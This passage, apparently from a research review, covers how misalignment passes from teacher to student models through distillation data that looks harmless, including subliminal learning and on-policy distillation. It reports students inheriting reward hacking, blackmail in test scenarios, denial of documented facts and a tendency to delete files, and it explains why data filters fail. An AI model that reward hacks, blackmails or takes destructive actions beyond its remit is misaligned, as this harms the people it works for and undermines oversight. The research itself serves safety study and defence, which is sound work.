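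With a teacher of 4 billion parameters, 30.6 percent of the scores were noisy. With a teacher of 235 billion parameters, 50.6 percent were noisy, which is no better than chance. The large teacher gave negative scores to about 97 percent of the answers, right or wrong. Yet a student trained only on solutions with noisy scores and another trained only on the rest both improved about as much as a student trained on everything.

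Part of this noise comes from how the score is defined. It compares the teacher's probability with the student's, so if the student is 99 percent sure of a correct answer and the teacher is 97 percent sure, the score is slightly negative, which would hardly affect training. Positive scores for wrong answers are also expected when the answer follows predictably from faulty reasoning. The signs of the scores on the final tokens are therefore weak evidence of whether the scores earlier in the solution were useful.

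In the next experiment, which is harder to explain away, Ding and Zhang removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20 percent of tokens the student had considered least likely when writing them. This worked about as well as on-policy distillation. A fixed score of +0.2 made the student collapse into garbled text within 40 steps. Their final method, OPSA, applies a larger penalty where the student is less certain. OPSA raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 13.4 to 48.9, while on-policy distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher reached 32.1.

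So a student can outdo its teacher's lessons by learning to avoid its own unlikely choices. But this student had a lot of unused ability, because the researchers had switched off its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. With that mode on, the student scored 46.6 before training and only 52.5 after training with OPSA. Most of the headline gain therefore probably came from relearning to write long solutions. OPSA also improved models from other families, usually by less.

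There is still evidence that teachers influence their students. In their study of which teachers help, Li and colleagues found that students gained much more from teachers that had undergone additional reinforcement learning than from otherwise similar teachers that had not. In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens rose from 72 to 91 percent. A student distilled from its own earlier checkpoint lost what it had learned since then. A general tendency to avoid unlikely tokens would not explain that loss.

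Both effects may occur in the same training run, which makes inherited values harder to study. If a student's harmful replies are among its less likely choices, penalizing unlikely tokens could make those replies rarer even if the teacher's values are no better than the student's. The same penalty could suppress a good habit that the student shows only occasionally. Nobody has tested this on refusals or honesty. To credit a change in behavior to the teacher, an experimenter would need a second student, trained in the same way but with a fixed penalty in place of the teacher's scores.

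## How a teacher's traits pass through data that look harmless

Experiments since 2025 have found that students can pick up a teacher's traits from examples that show no visible sign of them. In offline imitation, every example exists before training begins, so a developer who knows about a teacher's flaw can inspect the data and delete the examples that show it. But the student may still pick up the flaw from the examples that remain.

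### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as continuations of lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the teacher's original model on the lists and asked it for its favorite animal in many different ways. The student named owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a student trained on lists from a teacher without the trait. The same thing happened with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or worked through math problems.

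Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. A student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data.

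Later studies measured how large the effect can be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 lists from a teacher that loved wolves. The share of the model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent in the most favorable of eight training settings. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers 29.55 percent of the time. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues) measured how much of a teacher's willingness to answer harmful requests passed to students trained only on benign data. The transfer ratio was up to 0.61 for a Qwen model and about 0.3 for an older Llama model.

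### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that lists of numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. The only pair of different models that passed on preferences was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably trained from the same checkpoint. The lists therefore seem to contain model-specific patterns.

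They also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher. For any set of inputs, let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

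$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's step points partly toward the teacher unless the change that made the teacher had no effect on these outputs, and it never points away. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on some objective, such as liking owls, the student's step also improves that objective slightly. This holds for any inputs, including text the student wrote.

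A model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows how training on numbers can change a preference for owls. Its owl score is $u$ and its score for a certain number is $0.1u+v$, with both parameters starting at zero. Training has raised the teacher's $u$ to 1, so the teacher's number score is 0.1. A student trained to match this one score ends at $u\approx 0.01$ and $v\approx 0.10$, with 1 percent of the teacher's preference. If the student must also match the teacher on a second number, whose score is $0.2u+v$, the only solution is $u=1$ and $v=0$, which gives it the teacher's entire preference. In a student from another family, the first number's score might be $-0.1u+v$, and training it to match the teacher's 0.1 would lower its owl score.

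The theorem covers one small step of ordinary gradient descent toward the teacher's full outputs. Sampled text gives the same gradient only on average, and later steps may not keep pointing the same way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested multi-step training with a small network that had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights and trained only on random noise to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

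On 78 percent of the steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition. The overlap averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when the researchers subtracted the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. With a weaker remedy, which held the student close to its starting behavior early in training and then gradually relaxed that constraint, accuracy was still 49.0 percent.

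### What in the data carries the trait

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that training leaves some tokens *entangled*, so that making "owl" more likely also makes an unrelated token such as "087" more likely. A teacher with a preference for owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would pick up the preference. If so, removing the entangled numbers should stop the transfer, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the transfer continued when Schrodi and colleagues removed them. *Was It Owl a Dream* also found evidence against entanglement inside the model, where the animal's score rises from layer to layer while the scores of the supposedly entangled numbers stay constant. Entanglement also does not explain why a student that has learned a preference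 for cats never names them as its *least* favorite animal.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats may continue a list of numbers identically except at a few digits. If those digits carry the trait, a student that ignores them in training should not acquire it, and Nief and colleagues report that masking them eliminates the effect. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it does not explain how training on a few digits gives the student a preference.

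A preliminary experiment from November 2026 produced preferences without any teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on random numbers and estimated how each number would shift the model's favorite animal. They then retrained the original model without some numbers, chosen using those estimates, and this changed which animal it named. So particular numbers can push a model toward particular animals, as proposed in the entanglement account. But the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe, so a filter with a fixed list of suspicious numbers would be of little use.

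Blank and colleagues describe what the student learns in terms of a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behavior toward some trait when added to its internal activations. They found that the average shift an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher pointed in a similar direction to the average shift training caused in the student. An instructed teacher's numbers transmitted almost nothing after they removed the vector, and adding it to a teacher without the instruction made that teacher's numbers transmit the preference. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of the behavior it had acquired.

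The steering-vector account predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in a Qwen model, how well the vector alone could induce a preference correlated at 0.75 with how well students learned it. The vector had no effect for four of the animals, and students did not learn to prefer any of them. The account also predicts that traits will not transfer between model families. Steering OLMo, a model from another family, with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written when Qwen had the same trait.

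One result conflicts with this account. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector, but students of teachers with a written instruction do not. Blank and colleagues used teachers with written instructions in their main experiments, so the two groups disagree about such teachers. Blank and colleagues do not claim that steering vectors explain all of subliminal learning.

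Liu, Dong and colleagues studied how weak signals in separate examples add up. They measured the gap between each example's log-probability under the biased instruction and under a neutral one. The average gap over the biased teacher's outputs is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the output at all. For a single example, the gap hardly predicted how one training step would move the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85. The signal is therefore weakest when a reviewer checks examples one at a time. Adding a penalty for movement along the trait's direction reduced misaligned answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, but the penalty requires knowing which trait to look for.

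The last three accounts are compatible. The teacher's data differ from other data at the divergence tokens, repeated training on them shifts the student gradually, and the steering vector describes most of the resulting change.

### How easily the effect disappears

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its *rank*. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three models when they trained all the weights. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also mattered. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers had the same system prompt in training and testing. When it was tested without that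 prompt, it mentioned wolves in 12.9 percent.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA. That may be true of animal preferences passed through numbers in open language models, but it is not true of every network, because the digit classifier showed the effect without LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

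### Transfer between model families

Text with some meaning can pass a trait to a student from a different model family. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model answered everyday questions with short responses meant to express a love for one of five subjects, such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the subject directly or indirectly. They then removed any answer that a language model, told exactly what to look for, judged to have even a slight chance of being biased. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still began to name the subject as a favorite, but students trained on control data did not.

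These students seem to have learned from faint associations that any model could pick up. When asked which color best describes joy, the Catholic teacher answered gold and the British one answered cornflower blue. The students' mistakes also followed a meaningful pattern. For example, some that should have learned to love Stalin chose Lenin. A commenter on the post suggested calling this "subtle generalization" and keeping "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models. When a participant showed the datasets to Claude Opus 4.5 and explained the method, it identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Ronald Reagan.

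A good enough reviewer could in principle find every faint association in the data, but patterns specific to one model may be meaningless even to that reviewer. Choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student's should stop traits from passing through the model-specific patterns, but not through the associations.

### An agent that learns to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a trait more dangerous than a harmless animal preference, the tendency to delete things when a reversible action would do. Their teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to strongly prefer destructive tools. It wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including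 words like "remove", "purge" and "clean". They then trained a new copy of the original model on the rest.

The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the agent could delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving it. Only the first action that did more than gather information was scored. Over 1,500 trials, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, which came in at 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. The standard error of their average is about 15 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, although all three runs exceeded the original model's rate.

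Part of the increase came from the style of the teacher's plans, not from deletion. The teacher wrote short plans that committed immediately to one action, while the original model wrote longer plans with several steps. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another, the *format-matched control*, learned from a teacher trained on the biased teacher's tasks, with every destructive tool replaced by its reversible counterpart.

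They also built an environment where the tools actually ran. The agent had up to eight turns and could look at a file or a policy before acting.

| Model | Destructive first, one turn | Destructive first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
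| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When agents could investigate first, both controls chose destructive actions almost as rarely as the original model. The biased teacher's student chose them 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched control. Because these two students learned from plans in the same format, that gap is the best estimate of the inherited disposition.

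The researchers could not find what in the plans transmitted the bias. The biased teacher's surviving plans used milder actions than the format-matched control's plans, so a student that copied them literally would have become more cautious. A language model told to flag any hint of disposal removed only 1 of 1,200 plans, and the average rate afterward was 41.8 percent, no lower than before.

The filter may have leaked information about the teacher's bias. It removed 84, 39 and 68 percent of the biased teacher's plans in the three runs but almost none of the controls', so which tasks remained could have reflected the bias even if each remaining plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters the filter kept most of the plans, and the students still chose destructive actions first in 33.1 and 22.8 percent of trials, against baselines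 of 3.8 and 6.6 percent.

It is also unclear whether this is subliminal learning in the original sense. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5 percent against a baseline of 16.2 percent, and model-specific patterns should not produce that increase. But one of the student's three runs fell to 3.6 percent, so the average is weak evidence of transfer between families.

The inherited disposition mostly affected what the student did by default. When a task forbade deletion, students deleted something in at most 3 percent of trials in nearly every condition. A preference for reversible actions also passed from teacher to student, and the student applied this otherwise good preference where it was wrong. On tasks that required deletion, the student chose the reversible action 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible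 actions from this student's data, so ordinary imitation may be enough to explain the result.

### Deleting bad examples and replacing them

Filtering has also failed for models that learned to *reward hack*, or earn a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that discovered such hacks in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarize this result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic also found that a reward-hacking model still passed on misalignment when the training data included only episodes in which it had not hacked.

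There are two plausible explanations. The remaining episodes may show a hacker's way of thinking even when the final answer is honest, or the trait may pass through model-specific patterns if teacher and student share a starting model. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* offers some support for the first. There too, the student trained only on solutions without hacks and still learned to hack, and many of those solutions discussed the test cases in their reasoning. One author predicted that halving such mentions would shrink the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 percent in other models. A direct test would be to train a student from an unrelated model family on the same episodes, since model-specific patterns should not affect it.

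Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a similar test with a model closer to a commercial product. Researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers from different teachers. When the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These traits largely disappeared when the answers came from the models that had taught Olmo, an open model.

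The doubts about the date depended on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and the blackmail depended on 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them with the other teachers' answers removed the trait. The teacher and student had different initial weights, which the researchers take as evidence against subliminal learning in this case.

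Arthur Conmy repeated the comparison with open models in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*. A Nemotron student trained on answers from a Gemma teacher blackmailed in about 26 percent of trials, up from about 5 percent. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26 percent, but replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmails cut it to 8.7 percent.

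The same approach worked for honesty. A Llama student of a Qwen teacher denied about 35 percent of documented facts that are politically sensitive in China, up from about 1 percent before training. A filter had removed the answers it flagged on the subject, but it flagged only 4 of 20,000. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers lowered the rate to about 5 percent. When the Qwen teacher answered the same questions instead, the rate rose to 48 percent.

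Deletion probably fails because a student that has seen no role-play or political questions must still answer them, and it extrapolates from everything else the teacher wrote. A replacement answer shows the student what the developer wants in that situation. But the developer has to know which situations matter, and the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find a trait nobody has thought to test for. They fine-tune copies of the same starting model on several different datasets from one teacher and compare how the weights change. A skill such as coding should affect some of the changes much more than others, while a trait should affect all of them about equally. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary in each direction,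 then $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$ points toward what the datasets have in common. In tests on animal preferences in one Qwen model, amplifying the model's weight change along this direction made it mention the trait even in answers to unrelated questions, and removing that part of the change suppressed the trait with little loss of skill. The method would not work as well for a disposition that helps with the tasks, such as an agent's habit of acting without checking first.

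## Offline and on-policy training from a misaligned teacher

In most of the experiments that several groups ran in 2026, students acquired the teacher's trait through on-policy distillation, even though they trained only on their own text. The method had looked like a way to stop traits that pass through text the teacher wrote, as happened with number lists and agent plans.

### One misaligned teacher, three ways to copy it

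Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. To create a teacher, they took a Llama, Qwen or OLMo model that normally answers safely and fine-tuned it on 4,100 harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice. The twelve kinds combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Narrow training like this often makes a model misbehave in other areas, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The student was a fresh copy of the original model.

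The student trained on 240 ordinary prompts covering 29 topics and never saw the harmful answers. For SFT and off-policy distillation, the misaligned teacher wrote five answers to each prompt, and another model discarded those that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. This filter was stricter than the tests, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote as many answers to each prompt as had survived the filter, and the teacher scored the student's tokens under reverse KL. All three methods used the same prompts, batch size and number of updates, but the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each.

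The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The teachers were misaligned on advice or critiques in medicine or sports, and the tests used the same four kinds of request. The last column shows how much of the teacher's increase over the original model also appeared in the student.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Share of the teacher's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% | – |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% | 100% |
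| Student, SFT | 57.6% | 66% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 85% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 67.2% | 79% |

On-policy distillation passed on more of the misalignment than SFT did, even though the student was never trained on text the teacher had written. It also passed on more when Askin and colleagues averaged over all twelve kinds of teacher and all twelve kinds of test. The averaged rates are lower because they include summaries, which leave little room for harmful content.

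| Model | Teacher | SFT | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

The two kinds of distillation are effectively tied, since their order changes from model to model and even between two sets of Llama runs. SFT is clearly lower, probably in part because it trains the student on a single token at each position instead of the teacher's full probabilities. The filter may also help more in SFT, where the text is the target, so removing bad answers changes what the student imitates. In off-policy distillation, the misaligned teacher still supplies the target at every position of the text that remains after filtering.

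The teacher's scores might have only reinforced harmful answers that the student occasionally wrote by itself. To test this, the researchers had a model check each of the student's answers before the update and discard the bad ones, which made up 15 to 20 percent of the total. As in offline training, deleting bad examples did not prevent misalignment. After three passes through the prompts, the filtered and unfiltered Llama students gave misaligned answers 39.6 and 39.3 percent of the time. The rates were 37.6 and 36.8 percent for Qwen, and 33.8 and 34.4 percent for OLMo.

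The researchers also tested whether it matters who writes the training text. The original, aligned model wrote a fixed set of answers, and the researchers trained students to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities on those answers, using forward KL. These students became about as misaligned as students trained on text the teacher wrote.

### The teacher sets the direction, the data set the amount

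In SFT, the teacher both writes the text and supplies the labels. Distillation separates these jobs, because a teacher can give its probabilities for text by any author. Askin and colleagues used this to pair each of two misaligned Qwen teachers with text from each of two misaligned writers. One teacher and one writer had learned to give bad medical tutoring, and the other teacher and writer had learned to write bad sports summaries. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers on four kinds of request.

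| Teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

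Changing the teacher moves the average by 35 to 40 points, while changing the model that wrote the text moves it by less than 4, even when that model comes from another family. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, students averaged 62.4 percent when trained on text from Qwen, 59.9 percent on text from OLMo and 58.9 percent on text from Llama.

The choice of prompts made a much larger difference. When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with 7,500 competition mathematics problems, the Llama students' misalignment rates fell to 25.6 percent with SFT, 31.8 percent with off-policy distillation and 24.5 percent with on-policy distillation. These students trained on over six times as many different answers, for about twice as many updates, but inherited only a quarter to a third of the teacher's increase. All three rates were still far above the original 6.7 percent. In a smaller test with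 2,000 problems, off-policy distillation on the teacher's solutions gave a rate of 28.0 percent. With the dataset's reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written, the rate was still 21.8 percent.

Askin and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data act as a gate. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues suggests why. On any text, a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher, but how far it moves the student toward the teacher depends on how much the misalignment changed the teacher's predictions on that text. Learning to give bad medical advice probably changes few of the teacher's predictions on algebra problems.

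The rule is approximate, because the data can also affect which part of the teacher's misalignment the student inherits. A Llama student of a teacher misaligned on finance critiques gave misaligned finance critiques 65.5 percent of the time when the text came from a writer with the same flaw, and 54.2 percent of the time when the writer was misaligned on medical advice. The rule also does not cover SFT, where harmful text is itself the target.

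The researchers also distilled misaligned students from the original, aligned model, using 800 of the harmful answers that had misaligned them under SFT. With the aligned teacher supplying the probabilities, training on these answers reduced misaligned responses from 75.3 to 3.3 percent for Llama and from 70.1 to 0.4 percent for Qwen. On ordinary prompts, an aligned teacher restored students to nearly their original behavior with all three methods, whereas misaligned teachers never passed on all of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this difference.

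Developers can therefore learn little about what distillation will teach by reading the training text, and the teacher's behavior is a better guide. But every student in these experiments started from the same model as its teacher, which is the condition under which Cloud and colleagues' theorem predicts transfer.

### Correct answers from teachers with opposite dispositions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used students from other model families. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training on 22 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between reaching a goal and avoiding harm to people. One version learned to continue the scenarios by accepting the harm and the other by avoiding it. They tested both versions on ManagerBench, where an AI agent running an operation must decide whether to pursue its objective despite a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harmful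 option 50.6 percent of the time, the harm-accepting version 24.9 percent and the harm-avoiding version 56.3 percent. Neither version differed significantly from the original in how often it complied with openly harmful requests.

All the teachers then answered the same science, mathematics and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher answered correctly at least once, and trained each student by SFT on one teacher's correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows how often each student avoided the harmful option.

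| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The three teachers rank in the same order in every row, and the students mostly improved at the subject matter too. The comparison between teachers matters more than how much each student changed during training, because ordinary distillation from the original Qwen3 made every student more cautious. Two of the three students of the harm-accepting teacher also became more cautious, but much less than they would have with the original teacher.

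The difference between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers was 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.5 for Granite. Repeating the training twice with other random seeds gave 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. With a second pair of teachers, made from a Mistral model, the difference was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and almost zero for Granite. Transfer between families therefore happens, but it depends on the teacher and student. The disposition was also narrow, since students' compliance with openly harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers' dispositions. A drawback of the extra caution was that students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher were less willing to take the practical option when only property was at stake.

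To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen located the divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers' most probable next tokens differed. These made up about 2 percent of the text and were mostly ordinary words and formatting. Common examples were "how" and "spread" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and "hold" and "outcome" in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Leaving these positions out of the loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect. The divergence tokens therefore carry a disproportionate share of the disposition, but much of it lies in the rest of the text.

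Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not remove the difference in caution either. Each of the three student models rewrote the answers, and Tang and Yen trained all three students on each set of rewrites. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The gap ranged from 3.7 points when Ministral learned from its own rewrites to 26.5 points when Qwen2.5 learned from Granite's. The rewriter's own disposition sometimes affected the student too. When Ministral, the least cautious of the three models, rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5 became less cautious than it was before training, whichever teacher had written the originals.

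Finally, the researchers tried safety training after distillation. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, made all the students more cautious. For Granite, it raised harm avoidance from 28.1 to 65.5 percent in the student of the harm-accepting teacher, and from 44.7 to 72.5 percent in the student of the original teacher. The gap between the two students shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points. For Qwen2.5, the gap barely shrank, from 14.6 to 12.8 points. A developer who measured only the improvement from DPO would have no reason to suspect that the choice of teacher still mattered. Supervised training on safety data instead lowered every student's harm avoidance to below 8 percent, and each student then complied with at least 60 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test.

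### The on-policy version

Tang and Yen also ran an on-policy version with the same Qwen3 teachers. The student answered 6,943 of the same questions, and a teacher scored the tokens in its answers under reverse KL. Granite and Qwen3 divide text into tokens differently, so they split each Granite answer into the smallest pieces that started and ended on token boundaries for both models, then compared the two models' probabilities for each piece.

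Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5 avoided the harmful option 28.4 percent of the time after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8 percent after training with the harm-avoiding one. Granite avoided it 33.4 and 42.5 percent of the time, respectively. The gaps between the two teachers, 7.4 and 9.1 points, are much smaller than the 23 to 28 points in the main offline runs, or the averages of about 23 and 20 points over three offline seeds. However, who wrote the text was not the only difference between the two experiments.

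| | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Teacher's correct answers | Student's answers, right or wrong |
| Signal | Teacher's tokens | Teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Answers per update | 16 | 64 |
| Number of updates | About 870 | 217 |
| Length limit | 4,096 tokens, with the question | 1,536 tokens |

Both used AdamW, an optimizer whose updates typically move each parameter by at most about the learning rate. After accounting for the decline in the offline learning rate during training, the offline student's parameters could move about twenty times as far. Tang and Yen also fixed the on-policy settings in advance instead of tuning them. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that on-policy training protects a student. In the comparison by Askin and colleagues, which matched budgets and tuned the learning rate for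 each method, on-policy distillation passed on more than SFT. But those teachers and students had a shared start, so on-policy training may still offer some protection across model families.

In on-policy training, the Qwen2.5 student taught by the original teacher scored 35.5 percent on harm avoidance. The harm-accepting teacher lowered that score by 7 points, while the harm-avoiding teacher had no clear effect. This need not mean that bad dispositions transfer more easily than good ones, because the harm-accepting teacher was 26 points below the original teacher and the harm-avoiding teacher was only 6 points above it. If the student takes on about 28 percent of any difference, it should gain less than 2 points from the harm-avoiding teacher, which is too little to detect in this experiment.

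### A teacher that answers in Spanish

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) got a very different result in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They told a teacher to reason only in Spanish and distilled it into an English-speaking student on science questions. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could also see a correct worked solution, and the student had 1.5 billion parameters. They varied the source of the text and the divergence independently, which gave four kinds of training. The student switched almost completely to Spanish under three of them, but largely kept answering in English under on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

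| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | Spanish | Spanish |
| Student writes the text | Spanish | Mostly English |

Neither ingredient was enough by itself. Skills followed a different pattern in the same study. Across three reasoning tasks, with separately trained teachers that had no Spanish instruction, the best on-policy and off-policy students reached almost the same average accuracy (72 and 73 percent). The choice of divergence mattered more for these tasks. Students trained with forward KL scored between 71 and 73 percent in every setting, while those trained with reverse KL scored between 35 and 72 percent.

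Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once an answer has begun in English, the teacher still gives high probability to English despite its instruction. Reverse KL then lets the student match the teacher on English continuations without ever giving probability to the Spanish alternative. But training on student-written text with reverse KL did pass on misalignment in experiments by Askin and colleagues and by Tang and Yen.

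### Rare behavior and small shifts

A possible reconciliation is that on-policy reverse KL blocks behavior that the student almost never produces, but passes on small shifts in choices it makes all the time. The slopes of the two divergences show how this could work. Suppose the instructed teacher opens an answer in Spanish with probability 0.9, and the student does so one time in a million. Suppose also that, in an ordinary choice between two English words, the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.55 and the student gives it 0.50.

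| Choice | Teacher | Student | Slope of forward KL | Slope of reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open in Spanish | 0.9 | 0.000001 | −0.9 | −0.000016 |
| Pick one English word over another | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Reverse KL pushes the student about 3,000 times harder on the word choice than on the language. Forward and reverse KL are almost equal for small differences, so reverse KL doesn't filter them out as it does Spanish. An answer of a few hundred tokens also contains many such word choices, while its language is chosen only once, at the opening. If the teacher's disposition slightly alters many of these word choices, the student picks up a little of that disposition from every answer.

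Several results fit this account. On-policy forward KL passed Spanish on to the student, as expected from its large slope at the opening word. Filtering out the student's openly misaligned answers changed nothing, so most of the signal must come from answers that look acceptable. Masking the positions where the two Qwen3 teachers' top choices differed left 40 to 71 percent of the gap in harm avoidance. That remaining gap must have come from positions where the teachers' preferences differed less, although this experiment was offline.

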